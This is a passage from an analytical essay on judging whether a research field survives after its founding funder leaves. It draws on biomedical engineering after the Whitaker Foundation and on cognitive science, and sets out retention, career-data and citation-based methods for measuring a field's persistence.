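In the decade after Whitaker began its heavy spending, the number of accredited programmes rose by only 13. An evaluator in 2002, with four years of funding left, might have concluded that the money was achieving little. Most of the growth came later, both before and after the foundation closed in 2006. A programme typically needs more than four years to go from opening to accreditation, so most of those accredited between 2006 and 2010 must have opened while the foundation was still paying. Universities acting without Whitaker therefore can't be credited with all the programmes accredited after 2006.

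The 31 programmes added between 2012 and 2020 are better evidence, because many of them probably opened after the foundation closed. But some may be older programmes that applied late for accreditation. *BME education after Whitaker*, a set of slides from shortly before the closure, noted that more programmes were seeking accreditation. An evaluator would therefore want each programme's opening date.

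Permanent posts are more convincing evidence that a field has survived. The number of tenured or tenure-track posts in biomedical engineering grew by about 67 a year from 2001 to the mid-2010s, according to figures that engineering schools reported to the American Society for Engineering Education. The growth was nearly constant, with no obvious change after 2006. A university that gives someone tenure may be committing itself to thirty years of salary, so it is unlikely that so many would have kept adding posts in a subject they expected to fade.

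According to *Growth Factor*, an undated item in ASEE Prism, the number of schools with biomedical engineering programmes had almost doubled since 2002, while the number of graduates had more than tripled. The average number of graduates per programme had therefore risen by at least half, which a count of programmes alone would not show.

Graduate numbers are a less clear indicator of research activity. American universities awarded 4,374 bachelor's degrees in biomedical engineering in 2012, but only 19,890 people in the country held the job title of biomedical engineer in 2013, according to another article from IEEE EMBS. Nuclear engineering had 16,400 jobs and only 565 new graduates. Linsenmeier and Saterbak observe that biomedical engineering, unlike other branches of engineering, did not at first rely on an industrial market for its graduates. Many graduates go to medical school or into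 other kinds of work. High enrolment keeps departments solvent and so helps pay for professors who do research, but it would do so even if most students had no interest in research.

The slides included predictions that the field would "continue to prosper after 2006" and that the growth in programmes would slow. The first prediction was right, but the slowdown took longer. Linsenmeier and Saterbak wrote in 2020 that the number of programmes seemed to be reaching a plateau. A plateau need not be a sign of trouble, since only a limited number of engineering schools could open a programme.

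Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, gives Whitaker the most credit, but its claim that the foundation "essentially invented" the discipline is too strong, because 20 accredited programmes already existed in 1992 and Penn had awarded doctorates in the subject for decades. The slides also attribute the growth to advances in technology, better understanding of biological systems, and students' interest. *Biomedical Engineering Professional Skills Development* gives some of the credit to other funders. It puts the combined investment of Whitaker and another foundation, Wallace H. Coulter, at over $1 billion, and notes that federal spending on engineering and medical research was growing in the same period.

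The federal government's part is hard to separate from Whitaker's. In December 2000 President Clinton signed a law creating a new NIH institute for biomedical imaging and bioengineering. Its planned starting budget was about $100 million, and professional societies were lobbying for three or four times as much, according to Physics Today's *New NIH Institute Seeks to Serve Physicists and Engineers in Medicine*. *BME 2.0* argues that Whitaker's influence on the growth of the discipline probably led to the institute. If so, the institute's money resulted partly from the foundation's work. But Physics Today also reported that some scientists attributed the institute's creation to politics, and radiologists had lobbied for it for their own reasons.

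Comparing universities that narrowly won Whitaker's departmental awards with those that narrowly missed them could help estimate the foundation's share of the growth. If the losers opened departments a few years later anyway, the foundation mostly brought the growth forward. Without such a comparison, the evidence supports only the conclusion that Whitaker probably sped up the creation of departments a good deal, and that those departments did not need its funding afterwards.

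Counts of posts and degrees can miss a decline in research on untested ideas, because departments can thrive without it. Darrell Irvine, who received one of the last Whitaker research grants in 2003, told Bloom that the NIH was extremely unlikely to have funded the work, because he had a short track record and little data. He expected his results to win NIH support later. A researcher who started in 2007 with an equally untested idea would have had no Whitaker grant to apply for, and might have chosen a safer project.

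### Cognitive science and its surviving institutions

Linsenmeier and Saterbak found that most biomedical engineering undergraduates are expected to know a common core of material, which differs from what other engineers learn. Cognitive science, in which several disciplines study the mind together, also kept its journals and degrees, but researchers disagree about whether it is a coherent field.

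The Sloan Foundation, which later funded research on the microbiology of buildings, funded cognitive science from the late 1970s. In 1978 a committee reporting to the foundation named six contributing disciplines: psychology, artificial intelligence, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology. Researchers started the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977 and incorporated the Cognitive Science Society in 1979.

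A count of its institutions would suggest that cognitive science is a healthy field. The Cognitive Science Society added a second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, in 2009. Submissions to its first journal, *Cognitive Science*, rose from about 280 in 2014 to well over 400 in 2020, according to the society's *Welcome address from the incoming Executive Editor of the Cognitive Science Journal*. In 2018, 33 universities and colleges in North America offered a bachelor's degree in cognitive science.

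In *What happened to cognitive science?*, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) used four indicators to examine what these institutions contained: the departments of the journal's authors, the journal's citations, the doctorates of the professors who teach the subject, and undergraduate curricula. Rigoli, Goel and colleagues (2020), two of whom had worked on the original study, summarise the results in *Where is Cognitive Science Now?*.

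- **Authors.** Researchers in psychology departments wrote most of the papers in *Cognitive Science* from 2000 to 2018.
- **Citations.** The journals it cited and those that cited it came increasingly from cognitive psychology.
- **Doctorates.** Only four departments awarded a PhD in cognitive science. Most of their professors had trained in one of the older disciplines, psychology above all.
- **Curricula.** No single course was compulsory in all 33 degrees, and none of the degrees clearly required any anthropology.

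Núñez and colleagues found that seven of 33 institutions awarded a degree in cognitive science without requiring any course explicitly about the field, and only eight devoted more than half of the required coursework to such courses (figures reproduced in Goldrick, 2025, *Enhancing CogSci training to strengthen our field*). They concluded that the cognitive science programme of the 1970s had failed to become a coherent interdisciplinary field, and that psychology had largely absorbed its research.

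Goldrick describes another programme without its own department. Students take 14 courses for the major, of which two compulsory courses and about two optional ones are specifically for cognitive science students. Its dedicated staff amount to half a post. A university can keep such a degree going for decades at almost no cost because other departments teach most of it, so its survival is much weaker evidence that the field survived than the survival of a biomedical engineering department with its own professors. *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science*, an undated and apparently older report, found over 40 undergraduate programmes, most of them shared between departments. It may have used a different definition from Núñez and colleagues, so their lower figure in 2018 does not establish a decline, but there is also no sign of the growth that biomedical engineering had.

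The study drew eleven commentaries in *Topics in Cognitive Science*, many of which rejected its standard of success. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, argues that nobody had intended the field to have one unified theory. She asked two of the founders, and Don Norman replied that he had never expected a single coherent view of cognition and that no discipline has one. Allan Collins said that they had simply wanted a journal for theoretical exchange between AI, psychology and computational linguistics. Both were recalling events from forty years earlier and had just read an article calling their field a failure, but Collins's modest aim is plausible for a new journal.

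Other replies made similar arguments. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?’*, say the field is thriving in research and education, and attribute the negative verdict to criteria that don't suit it. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* accepts that the field did not develop as its founders expected but describes it as "alive and well". Goldstone (2019), in *Becoming cognitive science*, says the field's coherence comes from its questions about what minds are, where they come from and how they work. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, considers it too early to declare the field over.

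Gentner agrees with Núñez and colleagues that psychology dominates the field. In her sample, the first two issues of the journal in each decade, psychologists' share of the authors rose from about a quarter in 1978 to over half in 2008. She once gloomily projected that it would reach 100% by 2038. But she also cites later data from Richard Cooper, then the journal's editor, on the disciplines authors named when submitting papers. The share naming psychology fell from 78.0% in 2002–2006 to 70.7% in 2015–2019, so the rise seems to have stopped. The share naming AI or computer science fell much further, from 25.3% to 11.6%. Gentner suggests that many AI researchers now work in industry on projects that don't require them to think about cognition.

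Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, questions what the journal data can show. An author's department is an imperfect guide to their discipline, because anthropologists who study cognition often work outside anthropology departments. Citations between journals also miss books, which anthropologists prefer. She gives the example of a paper in *Cognitive Science* with 51 references. Over half were to anthropology, but only two were to articles in anthropology journals.

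Bender also examined the society's second journal, *Topics*, and found a wider mix, with anthropological work in 13 of its 42 themed collections up to 2018. Its editors actively recruit work from outside the mainstream, so the collections reflect what they want to publish. Submissions to the older journal are better evidence of what researchers produce without prompting. Bender writes that the conference's timing and cost put it out of reach of most anthropologists, so attendance partly reflects who is able to come. She does not dispute the data on doctorates and curricula, which she considers especially discouraging because a field's future depends on its training.

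The professors' doctorates may understate how well the field survived. A professor hired in 1990 was unlikely to have a PhD in cognitive science, because so few people did. Looking only at recent appointments would be fairer. If the four departments still hired mostly psychologists when their own graduates were available, that would be good evidence that the field was not reproducing itself.

*Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science* (Abburu and Mukherjee, 2024), a later comparison of papers published between 2012 and 2022, suggests that psychology's dominance persisted. Psychology departments employed 57% of first authors in the cognitive science journals and 59% in *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal, so the cognitive science share is about what one would expect if the field were simply a part of psychology. Eight of the ten most common keywords in the cognitive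 science journals were also among the ten most common in psychology. The two exceptions, computational modelling and language acquisition, are close to what the founders had hoped to bring in from AI and linguistics. Abburu and Mukherjee acknowledge that other studies have found the field becoming more interdisciplinary.

Cognitive science may also have influenced psychology. Gentner credits it with making it acceptable for psychologists to theorise about internal mental structures and to build intricate computational models. If she is right, psychology departments took in the field's methods as well as its people, and a psychologist who publishes in *Cognitive Science* today may be doing what the founders wanted. The journal's incoming editor noted that it had also published early papers on neural networks and learning that later influenced AI and education research.

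Núñez and colleagues provide good evidence that the disciplines did not merge into one, but a field can survive without a unified theory or a standard curriculum. Cognitive science still attracts papers, students and new editors. However, it has few posts of its own and relies on psychology departments to employ most of the people who publish in it, which a list of its journals and degrees would not have shown. It is therefore somewhere between a field that persists under its own name and one that an older discipline has absorbed.

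### Strong and weak readings

Institutions can survive through inertia, so they are most informative when someone has to make a new decision about them, such as when an editor steps down, a publisher's contract expires, a professor retires, or a university considers opening a department. If people commit again with other money after the founding funder has gone, the field must still be worth something to them.

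| Reading taken after the funding ended | Strength as evidence of survival |
|---|---|
| A journal or degree still exists under the same name | Weak, especially if other departments teach the degree |
| A publisher launches a new journal | Weak until submissions and editors show who wants it |
| Conference attendance holds up | Weak if a sponsor pays for travel, moderate if attendees or their employers do |
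| Submissions keep pace with those of neighbouring journals | Moderate, since the authors may come from one older discipline |
| The number of graduates rises | Strong for teaching, weak for research |
| Universities open new departments with their own money | Strong |
| Universities refill permanent posts in the same subject | Strong, particularly if they hire people with doctorates in the field |

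The same checks apply while the field's original funder is still paying. In AI alignment, for example, an evaluator can sort venues and doctoral programmes by who covers their costs.

The closure of a journal or degree programme should count for more than its survival, because institutional inertia tends to keep existing ones running. But when a department disappears in a merger, its professors may keep their posts and teach the same material under another name, so the evaluator has to find out where they went.

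## CVs, job titles and careers

Researchers name their field on CVs, in job titles, on university pages and in the keywords of their online profiles. An evaluator can use these labels to find out where people went after a department closed or a grant ran out. But the labels are easy to adopt. While the programme that founded a field is still awarding grants, a soil microbiologist who hopes for one has as much reason to write "indoor microbiology" on a CV as someone who has studied buildings for years. The same incentive probably explains some of the spread of the word "nano".

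A field's label on a CV or in a job title is stronger evidence after the funding has ended. A researcher who still uses the label when applying for a job five years later must think it helps her, or at least describes her work. A profile that has not been updated since the programme ended is no evidence either way, so evaluators should count only labels that people have written or updated since then. A dropped label is also ambiguous, because the field may have been absorbed into others.

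### Asking researchers directly

In their study of the Sloan programme, Hicks and colleagues sought a more precise self-description by emailing 80 funded researchers to ask what percentage of their work they considered microbiology, building science or "other". Thirty replied. The team hoped to find a feature of the respondents' publications that matched their answers and use it to classify all the other authors automatically. They tried the journals' subject areas, all the words in the abstracts, and the 1,000 most informative words, but found no usable link.

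Thirty answers are very few for training a classifier on thousands of words, so this failure doesn't show that the researchers described themselves inaccurately. Asking researchers what percentage of their work is on buildings is still useful, because that share can fall from 60% to 10% while their job title stays the same. Asking the same 80 people again now would take little effort, though those who had left the subject would probably be the least likely to reply.

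### Sources of career data

| Source | What it records | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| CVs | Jobs, degrees and grants, with dates | People tailor them to the post they want, and those who have left research rarely post them online |
| ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent number | Whatever the researcher enters | Most records are incomplete, and funders push their grantees to register |
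| Google Scholar keywords | Interests the researcher chose | They carry no dates, and use varies by discipline |
| University pages | Current staff and their titles | Universities overwrite them, and often list professors more fully than temporary staff |
| Job advertisements | Subjects in which employers want to hire | One advertisement may name several subjects, and it doesn't show whom the employer hired |
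| Official surveys of new doctorates | Field of the degree and immediate plans | Graduates choose from a fixed list that may lack a new field, and the record stops at graduation |

ORCID looks like the easiest of these to use on a large scale, but its records are often incomplete. Spinellis (2023, *Open reproducible publication research*) counted 14.8 million records, of which 23% listed a job and fewer than 6% listed any keywords. *Measuring Research Information Citizenship Across ORCID Practice* (2021) found that funded researchers adopt ORCID at rates well above their countries' averages, because funders and publishers require it. If newcomers stop registering once no funder requires it, the field will seem to shrink faster than it does.

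As more researchers register with ORCID, a count of a field's registered authors can rise even if the number of researchers does not. In four areas of biology, *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) found that the share of authors with an ORCID number had risen substantially since 1993. Data drawn from the registry also over-represent early- and mid-career researchers and under-represent Asian names, according to *ORCID-linked labeled data for evaluating author name disambiguation at scale* (2021).

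Google Scholar keywords have been checked against publication records in at least one field, bibliometrics. Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and Delgado López-Cózar (2018), in *Author-level metrics in the new academic profile platforms*, assembled 811 profiles, mainly by searching for keywords such as "bibliometrics" and "science policy". They removed people whose work was unrelated to the subject and classed the rest as specialists if at least half of their most-cited papers (those that count towards the h-index) were about bibliometrics. 48.8% qualified. The others had published on it occasionally or worked in neighbouring areas. Some of the keywords were broad, so not all of the others were overstating their expertise, but counting people by keyword would have given about twice the number of specialists. Keyword counts are less reliable still for comparing fields, since *Research Topics Map*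 (2017) found many more profiles in computer science and physics than in history and psychology.

### Retention and replacement

Researchers can change a keyword to suit a funder more easily than they can change their publications or jobs. An evaluator can use publication and job records to calculate retention, the share of a starting group still working in the field after a given number of years. If a share d of the remaining group leaves each year, retention after n years is (1 − d)^n. At a yearly exit rate of 10%, 59% of the group (0.9^5) remains after five years, compared with 33% at a rate of 20%.

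A field can lose people at these rates without shrinking. If it has 100 researchers and 10% leave each year, it needs ten entrants a year to hold its size, and after five years 59 of its 100 members will be from the original group. If the founding funder then withdraws and nobody new joins, the field will fall below half its size within seven years, even if members leave no faster than before. The retention rate would look normal, so the evaluator has to count entrants as well.

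Recruitment may depend on the field's size. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) describes a model that treats a research topic like an infection. If x people are working on the topic and y others might join, in a short period a·x leave and b·x·y enter, where a and b are constants. The field stays the same size when b·y equals a. With 100 researchers, 500 potential recruits and a yearly exit rate of 10%, b has to be 0.0002 to replace the ten people who leave in a year. If fellowships accounted for half of b, it drops to 0.0001 when they end. Only five people then join in the first year, and fewer join each year after that because a smaller field has fewer members to attract recruits. The model is crude because an advertised fellowship can reach people who have never met anyone in the field.

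### What counts as a high exit rate

Scientists leave research all the time, so an exit rate means little without a baseline. Kwiek and Szymula's *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (2024) used a publication database to follow 142,776 scientists in 38 countries who first published in 2000. It counted scientists as having left science after their last paper. By this measure, 70% were still publishing after five years and 52% after ten. Scientists who started in 2010 left faster, with 42% still publishing after nine years, compared with 55% of the 2000 group.

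Among researchers who started in 2000, the yearly exit rate peaked at about 8% in the third year and fell below 5% by the twelfth. Retention should therefore be lower in a programme that pays mostly for doctoral students and postdocs than in one that pays for professors, whatever happens to its budget. Retention also differs by country. Among women in medicine who started in 2000, 42% in Germany and 72% in Portugal were still publishing after ten years. The evaluator needs a comparison cohort of researchers from the same disciplines and countries, at the same career stage, who did not depend on the founding programme.

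The data may also be censored, meaning that they end before the evaluator can tell whether some people have left. A year without a paper is weak evidence that someone has left. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of scientists active between 1996 and 2011 published every year. Kwiek and Szymula, who had data up to 2022, counted people as leavers only if their last paper was from 2018 or earlier, and marked everyone who had published after that as censored.

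The standard way to handle censored cases is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which multiplies together the shares who stay each year, counting only people the evaluator can still observe. Suppose an evaluator follows 100 researchers from the dates their grants ended. Ten leave in the first year and nine in the second. Another 31 have no third year of data because their grants ended too recently. Of the remaining 50, five leave in the third year. Estimated three-year retention is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. Counting the 31 as stayers would give 76%, and counting them as leavers would give 45%.

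Even a four-year wait may not be quite enough to tell whether a scientist has stopped publishing. In Kwiek and Szymula's 2000 group, the yearly exit rate rises again from about 4.5% in the twelfth year to 7.2% in the nineteenth, the last before their cut-off. Most of these scientists were too young to retire, so part of the rise probably comes from people who are between papers and will publish again. An evaluator who saw a similar rise at the end of a funded field's data could easily mistake it for an effect of the funding ending.

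### Leaving the subject and leaving research

A microbiologist who stops publishing on buildings may have gone back to studying soil, taken a job at a company that makes air filters, or become a schoolteacher. If she uses methods from the programme in her soil research, that is a small instance of absorption. If she is at the filter company, she may still be using her skills in the field although she no longer publishes. Kwiek and Szymula's measure would count the company job and the teaching job as the same kind of exit, and they acknowledge that people who stop publishing may still teach, manage or do research in firms. CVs are most valuable for telling these cases apart, and an evaluator can collect them by hand for a few hundred people. But a CV may not show whether a former AI alignment fellow who joined an AI company works on alignment there.

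The evaluator should calculate retention in the subject and retention in research separately. Suppose that five years after the funding ended, 40% of the funded researchers still publish on the subject and 70% still publish at all. If 70% of the comparison cohort also still publish, the end of the funding moved people to other subjects but didn't push them out of research. If 85% of the comparison cohort still publish, the end of the funding probably did both.

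The number of people who seem to change subjects depends on where the evaluator draws the boundaries between them. In *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling*, 91% of authors had published in only one subfield when the analysis covered ecology, epidemiology and oncology. When it also included a category for other biology, the share fell to 72%.

Researchers also change subjects without any push from a funder. Gautheron describes earlier research on 103,246 physicists, most of whom gradually moved to entirely different topics over their careers, though often within the same general area. The biomedical researchers interviewed for the Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* gave reasons such as chance discoveries, failures and curiosity. Gautheron's own study of 2,094 high-energy physicists found that they tended to move to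 areas where they could reuse what they already knew. They changed more if their collaborators had varied expertise and less if they had large networks. But the study included only people with at least five papers in both 2000–2009 and 2015–2019, so it can't show why others left the field.

Researchers tend to leave a field gradually, so there is often no clear exit date. An evaluator could count people as members of the field while at least a third of their papers are on the subject, then repeat the calculation with thresholds of a tenth and a half to see whether the conclusion changes.

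### Whether grants change what people study

A researcher's subject before a grant is a strong guide to their subject afterwards. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, matched British researchers who had won grants on themes chosen by the funder with similar researchers who had proposed their own topics, 10,475 people in all. Those with thematic grants changed their research interests more, but both groups tended to drift back towards their earlier subjects when the money ended.

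RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* found even less movement in Norway and Switzerland. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a distinctive focus, but the same researchers' other papers changed only a little, about as much as those of researchers with untargeted grants. An evaluator who looked only at funded papers would therefore overestimate how much the funder had changed researchers' careers.

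However, there is evidence that funding can bring researchers into a field. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) found that American energy researchers moved closer to the topic of their grant than matched controls did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an agency that tries to attract scientists from outside clean energy. The study does not show that researchers stay in the field.

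The choice of controls may also matter. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, found that applicants to a targeted call moved towards its topic more than non-applicants, but that rejected applicants moved about as much as funded ones. Applicants may already have been moving towards the topic, or writing the proposal may have drawn them in. If the controls in the energy study had mostly not applied for the same grants, its result is compatible with this one. Rejected applicants, like the universities that narrowly missed Whitaker's awards, are a better comparison than non-applicants because they too wanted to work on the subject.

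Most of these studies follow researchers who were already established enough to win grants and so had earlier subjects to return to. Doctoral students trained entirely in the new field do not, which is a reason for a founding funder to pay for students. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) gives a related reason, suggesting that researchers whom targeted funding draws away from familiar areas may produce less influential work.

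### What lost and delayed grants do to careers

Students and postdocs are the people most likely to leave when funding stops. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) examined American laboratories whose main NIH research grant lapsed for more than 30 days. In laboratories with only one such grant, the interruption made staff about 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, and students and postdocs 6.1 points more likely. About half of those who lost their jobs left the country, and 87% published less than before. Professors and people in laboratories with several grants were largely unaffected.

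A funding gap of a few months is much milder than the end of a programme, so losses could be considerably larger when a field's founding funder withdraws. They would also be easy to miss, because the professors would still be on their universities' web pages, with the same titles and perhaps the same keywords, after the people who might have replaced them had gone. An evaluator should therefore report retention separately for trainees and permanent staff, and record which laboratories had a second funder before the first one withdrew.

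Established scientists seem more likely to change subject than to leave research. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) compared US-based scientists affected by tensions between the United States and China with a control group. The affected scientists received 17.5% less federal funding a year and were more likely to move away from their usual topics. Their new papers also shared fewer references with their earlier work. They tended to switch before receiving any new grant, so grants already won don't fully explain the change. If a field's funding is under threat, the evaluator should identify the starting group from the time researchers first had reason to worry, because a later date would miss some who had already left the field.

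Recent American cuts will provide a larger test. According to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026), the NIH terminated 2,291 active grants in 2025, worth roughly $2.5 billion, and early-career researchers and women lost a disproportionate share. In *Existential dread* (2026), physics students and postdocs describe losing fellowships and finding that research opportunities they had hoped to join no longer exist. These accounts don't show how many trainees will leave. Under Kwiek and Szymula's rule, someone whose last paper came out in 2025 could not be counted as a leaver until the end of 2029.

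Entry is quicker to measure, because each doctoral dissertation has a date and a subject. Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, counted American dissertations on each energy technology from 1980 to 2020 and compared them with the Department of Energy's research budgets. Budgets tend to rise for technologies that are already promising and would attract students anyway, so they took the difference between what the department requested and what Congress granted, and used only the part they could not predict from the request and party politics. In their preliminary results, 10% more funding led to roughly 2–4% more dissertations, at a cost of $3–6 million for each additional one.

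If the relationship works the same way in reverse, halving a technology's budget would reduce new dissertations by about 13–24%. The loss would be small relative to the cut, presumably because students have other sources of support. But the formula can't be extended to a complete withdrawal, since it predicts no dissertations when funding is zero. The counts are also rough, because Dugoua and colleagues identified energy research by searching for words in titles and abstracts. When they tested this method on patents, it found only 36% of those officially classified as energy technology.

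## Citation communities and a field's share of publications

Researchers who take a method into another discipline may stop using the field's name, but they usually still cite the work they build on. An evaluator can therefore use citations to find papers that a keyword search would miss. Citations also show who uses a field's results, which a list of its authors or journals cannot.

A citation community is a group of papers that cite one another more than they cite, or are cited by, other papers. An evaluator can identify a field's community in the funded years and then see whether it grows, shrinks or merges with a neighbouring one after the funding ends.

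### Finding a community and following it

The evaluator first chooses what counts as a link between two papers. *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) describes three common choices:

- Direct citation links two papers if one cites the other.
- Bibliographic coupling links them if they have at least one reference in common.
- Co-citation links them if a third paper cites both.

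Clustering software then sorts the papers into groups with many links inside them and few between them. In 2012 Ludo Waltman and Nees Jan van Eck of Leiden University sorted 10 million papers this way, using 97 million direct citations. The evaluator also must choose how fine the groups should be. A coarse setting might put papers on the microbes in buildings in one group with research on air quality, while a fine one might split them into separate groups on moulds, viruses and dust.

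Specialists disagree about which kind of link gives the most accurate groups. In *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, Klavans and Boyack (2015) took papers with at least 100 references and found that direct citation was best at gathering each paper's references into a few groups. In *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications*, Waltman, Boyack and colleagues (2019) judged groups by how similar the wording was among the papers in each group, and found bibliographic coupling more accurate. Boyack worked on both studies, so the results probably differ because the tests did.

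In a study of survival, timing matters more than these differences. Suppose a programme ended in 2020 and the evaluator wants to cluster the papers of 2023 to 2025. Few of them will have cited one another yet, and few later papers will have cited two of them together. Bibliographic coupling can link them as soon as they are published because it uses only their reference lists. *Citation-based clustering of publications using CitNetExplorer and VOSviewer* (2017) favours direct citation partly because co-citation and bibliographic coupling produce so many links that computation can become difficult, but that is unlikely to be a problem with the few thousand papers of a single field.

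To follow a community over time, the evaluator can cluster overlapping periods, such as 2014–2018 and 2016–2020, and match groups that share many papers. A simpler method is to cluster all the years at once and count each group's papers by year, as *A Bibliometric Model for Identifying Emerging Research Topics* (2017) did with about nine million papers from 2003 to 2012. With this method, though, later papers affect how the software groups earlier ones. If a field split in 2020, the software may show two separate communities as far back as 2005.

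### How the boundary changes the verdict

*Coping with the delineation of emerging fields* (Muñoz-Écija, Vargas-Quesada and Chinchilla Rodríguez, 2019) compares several ways of defining the boundaries of nanotechnology. A keyword search found about a million papers from 2000 to 2016, spread over 3,433 of the roughly 4,000 groups in a citation map of all science. Only 35 of those groups had at least 60% of their papers match the search, and they contained 332,739 papers. Nanotechnology was therefore about three times as large when measured by the keyword search as when measured by those 35 groups.

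The choice of boundary can change the conclusion about whether a field survived. Suppose a field's core groups publish 300 papers a year and other groups publish 700 that match its keywords. Five years after the funding ends, the core groups publish 150 and the others 850. The field's output is unchanged at 1,000 papers if both sets are counted, but it has halved if only the core groups are. Both counts are correct, and together they suggest that other disciplines are absorbing the field.

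The choice of keywords can also create a false decline. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* covers computer simulations in which many individuals, such as animals or cells, follow simple rules. Ecologists mostly call these "individual-based models". Epidemiologists did too until around 2010, but 87% of their papers used only "agent-based model" by 2024. Anyone who searched only for the older name would have concluded that the method had stalled in epidemiology, when its use was growing. A boundary based on citations would be less sensitive to such a change. Klavans and Boyack advised against defining disciplines by lists of journals, which they found highly inaccurate.

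*Scale-free identity* (2024), which maps the science of social networks, describes a research domain as a core and a periphery with a fuzzy boundary. If so, no single boundary is correct, and evaluators should report results for both a narrow and a wide one. *Constructing the Field of Philanthropic and Nonprofit Studies* (2026) suggests asking a field's leading scholars how central each keyword is. For a funded field, the evaluator should also ask people who never had a grant from the programme, because grantees may have reasons to draw the boundary widely.

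A field's boundary should not depend on what the evaluator wants to measure. Clustering software looks for groups of papers that cite one another, so any group it finds will have a high share of internal citations, whether or not the field is unusually inward-looking. *Scale-free identity* deals with a similar problem by drawing the boundary from words and citations but not authorship, so that authorship can be studied separately. An evaluator who wants to study citations should instead define the field by words or by a list of authors.

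### Insider citation share

The insider citation share is the share of citations to a field's papers that come from the field's authors. If a field's papers receive 1,000 citations in a year, and 700 of them are in papers with at least one author from the field, the share is 70%.

Many researchers measure the share of references in a field's papers that go to other papers in the field. *A bird's-eye view of scientific trading* (2012) uses this measure to rank 221 fields by how self-contained they are. It can differ greatly from the share of citations to the field's papers that come from within the field. For example, statisticians might cite mainly other statisticians while scientists in every discipline cite them. The second measure is more useful for studying survival because it falls when outsiders take up the field's work.

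Neither share means much until the evaluator compares it with the share expected from the field's size. In a large field, nearly all citations will be internal even if researchers ignore its boundaries. To estimate the expected share, *Limited knowledge exchange* keeps the citations between all the biological papers on agent-based models fixed and randomly swaps the subfield labels of papers from the same year. It then recalculates the share of each subfield's references that stay within it. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range that size and year alone would produce.

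| Subfield | Papers | References that stay within the subfield | Range expected from size and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 3,654 | 83% | 58–65% |
| Epidemiology | 1,309 | 81% | 12–16% |
| Oncology | 347 | 69% | 2–5% |

Oncology has the lowest share of the three but is the most inward-looking for its size, at about 18 times its expected share. Ecology's share is only 1.4 times its expected share, but the expected share was so high that the ratio could not have exceeded about 1.6. To allow for this ceiling, an evaluator can calculate how much of the gap between its expected share and 100% each subfield covers. Epidemiology then ranks first with 78%, followed by oncology with 68% and ecology with 56%. Because the ranking depends on the formula, an evaluator should choose one before looking at the results.

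These shares leave out many citations, because the analysis counted only those between biological papers on agent-based models. A paper that simulates a tumour probably also cites dozens of cancer papers that aren't about agent-based models, and the analysis left those citations out.

Random citation is also an unrealistic standard. Someone who models tumours has little reason to cite a model of a fish population, so almost any subfield will seem inward-looking by comparison. *Co-citations in context* (2019) found that random citation models matched real citations better when they shuffled references only within a discipline than when they ignored disciplines. Shuffling the labels removes the effect of size, but to judge whether the remaining difference is unusual, the evaluator needs to compare the field with neighbouring fields of a similar size and age.

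A new field has little literature of its own and draws on older fields, as *A bird's-eye view of scientific trading* points out. Singh and colleagues studied fields on the preprint server arXiv and found that authors relied less on references to other fields as their own field matured. Founding programmes usually pay for young fields, so the insider share may well rise in the years around the end of funding even if the loss of funding has no effect on it.

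### A field's share of all papers

A field's size has to be compared with that of the whole scientific literature, because the literature keeps growing. Singh and colleagues therefore measured each field's share of the papers published each year, using 1.45 million papers and the subject tags chosen by each paper's authors. The total doubled about every six years, so a field that published 500 papers every year would have lost half its share in that time.

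How fast a steady field seems to decline depends on the total the evaluator divides by. Attaccalite and Barland (2012), in *Trends in condensed matter physics*, made the same calculation with a database of physics abstracts, where the total doubled only about every 16 years, so the field with 500 papers a year would take about 16 years to lose half its share. Part of the growth on arXiv came from computer scientists, who began to post much more of their work. A drop in share caused by their papers would be misleading as evidence that a field of physics had declined, so an evaluator should use the total for the field's parent discipline.

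The curve that fitted most of Singh and colleagues' fields is a Gumbel curve, a lopsided hump that rises quickly and falls slowly. Its formula is

G(t) = (1/β) × e^(−z) × e^(−e^(−z)), where z = (t − α)/β.

Here t is the number of years since the field's first paper, α is the year the field's share peaks and β sets the width of the hump. If α is 10 and β is 5, the share is 1% of its peak in year 0, 49% in year 5, 69% in year 15 and 32% in year 20.

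If such a field had lost its founding funder in year 15, its share would have fallen by more than half by year 20 even if the withdrawal had done no harm. An evaluator who knew only the shares in those two years would probably have blamed the withdrawal.

The curve can't be used to predict that a growing field will decline, because Singh and colleagues included only fields with a single visible peak and at least ten years of papers. All 72 fields that qualified, out of 175, had already risen and fallen. The good fits show that fields which rise and fall once do so in a similar way. The test was also lenient, because a field passed unless the test detected a difference between the curve and the data. With at most about thirty yearly values per field, it would have missed all but large differences.

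Attaccalite and Barland found topics that had not declined at all. They explain the usual rise and fall with two equations:

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K) and dK/dt = −sP.

P is the share of scientists working on a topic, and K is the share that the topic can support. P grows at a rate r while it is below K, but researchers gradually use up open questions and easy grants, so K falls at a rate that depends on s. After the peak, P shrinks by a steady percentage each year. In this model, a founding funder raises K by paying for posts, and K drops at once when the funder leaves.

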